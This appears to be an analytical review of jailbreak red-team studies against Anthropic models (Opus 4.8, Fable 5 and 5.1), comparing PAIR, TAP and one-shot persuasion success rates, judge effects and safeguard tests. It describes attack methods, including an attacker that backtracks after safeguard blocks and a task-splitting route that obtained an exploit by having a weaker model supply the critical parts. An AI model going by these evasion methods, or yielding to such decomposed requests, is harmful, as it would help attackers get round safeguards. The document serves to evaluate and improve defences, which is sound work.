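The PAIR results cover only 38 of the 55 topics for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5, and Franco abandoned the run against Fable 5.1 because of its cost. Franco calls the 4.7% success rate against Fable 5 a lower bound, but only the number of successes is one, because the rate could have fallen if the missing topics were harder to break.

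### Early success and the cheapest attack

TAP ran for at most three steps in this study. The first step produced about half of its successes on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (364 of 670 on Fable 5.1), and the third step added few. The totals for both models match neither the number of confirmed successes nor the number the quick scorer flagged, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Franco infers that further steps would help the attacker little. But early successes are normal when requests differ in difficulty, and they don't show how high the success rate would go with more steps. In He and colleagues' tests on other models, TAP's success rate nearly doubled between 5 and 100 calls. Three steps are too few to rule out a similar rise on the Anthropic models.

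Against Fable 5.1, an attacker would barely need a search. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 597 requests, compared with 685 for TAP. Persuasion succeeded once every 13 requests, compared with once every 237 against Fable 5. TAP succeeded about once every 11 searches, but each search takes several target calls. If a search averaged ten calls, TAP would need about 114 calls per success, nearly nine times as many as persuasion.

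### Tests with the safeguards switched on

Anthropic's system card also reports tests of Fable 5.1's full cybersecurity safeguards. In one, an automated attacker had up to 400 calls to complete a task such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checked whether it had succeeded. The attacker learned when a safeguard had blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

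This is consistent with Franco, who found both Fable models strong on cybersecurity. The large difference between them was on topics such as manipulation and fraud, which Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover.

Outside testers had little success either. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 with both harmful and legitimate uses. The attacker got useful information on two questions, both from the second group.

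Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, they got one by splitting the task into requests that looked harmless and having a less capable model supply the critical parts. Anthropic's policy allowed most of the individual requests, so a success rate based on single replies would miss this kind of misuse. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, but its system card doesn't report a test of this.

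### Why the rates differ from those on equal budgets

TAP's success rates of 5.0% to 8.8% are far below those in He and colleagues' equal-budget tests, where it averaged 70.3% on open models and GPT-4o with 100 target calls. With 20 calls, it still succeeded on 43% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% of requests to GPT-5. The studies differ in their judges, budgets, attacker models, requests and targets.

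PAIR's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Franco's quick scorer flagged about 49% of PAIR's attempts against Opus 4.8, as calculated from the number of confirmed successes and the share that the panel upheld. The panel, judging the same replies, put the success rate at 7.7%. PAIR's limit of 96 calls per request was close to the 100 calls with which it averaged 54% to 61% in the other tests, so a more lenient judge could have brought the two studies' results close together.

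The low figure may also understate what PAIR can do, because the scorer's false successes ended many searches early.

For TAP, the judge accounts for much less of the difference. The scorer flagged about 16% of TAP's attempts on Opus 4.8, 8% on Fable 5 and 9% on Fable 5.1. Even if the panel had upheld all of them, the rates would have stayed well below 43%. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority vote of three judges, and TAP's rate on Opus 4.8 was still only about 11%. The scorer may have missed some successes, though, and the panel never saw those.

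The query budget is unlikely to explain the rest of the gap, because TAP averaged 16.4% with a single call in the equal-budget tests, while Franco's version sent several prompts over its three steps. The attacker models should have favored Franco's version, since they had 27 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for He and colleagues' attacker.

That leaves the requests and the targets. The two studies share neither, so the published data can't separate their effects. Franco's rates ranged from zero to 45.6% depending on the topic, so a different mix of requests could change the average substantially. The targets differ in their refusal training and in whatever filters were active.

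The clearest evidence on safeguards comes from experiments that changed them and kept the requests the same. Constitutional Classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate about twentyfold, and the system prompt cut Fable 5.1's harmful replies to plain requests about elevenfold. Effects of that size could account for the whole gap between open models and guarded ones. To measure their actual share, researchers would have to run TAP with the same judge on JailbreakBench's 100 requests against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, once with and once without the production safeguards, which only the companies can switch off.
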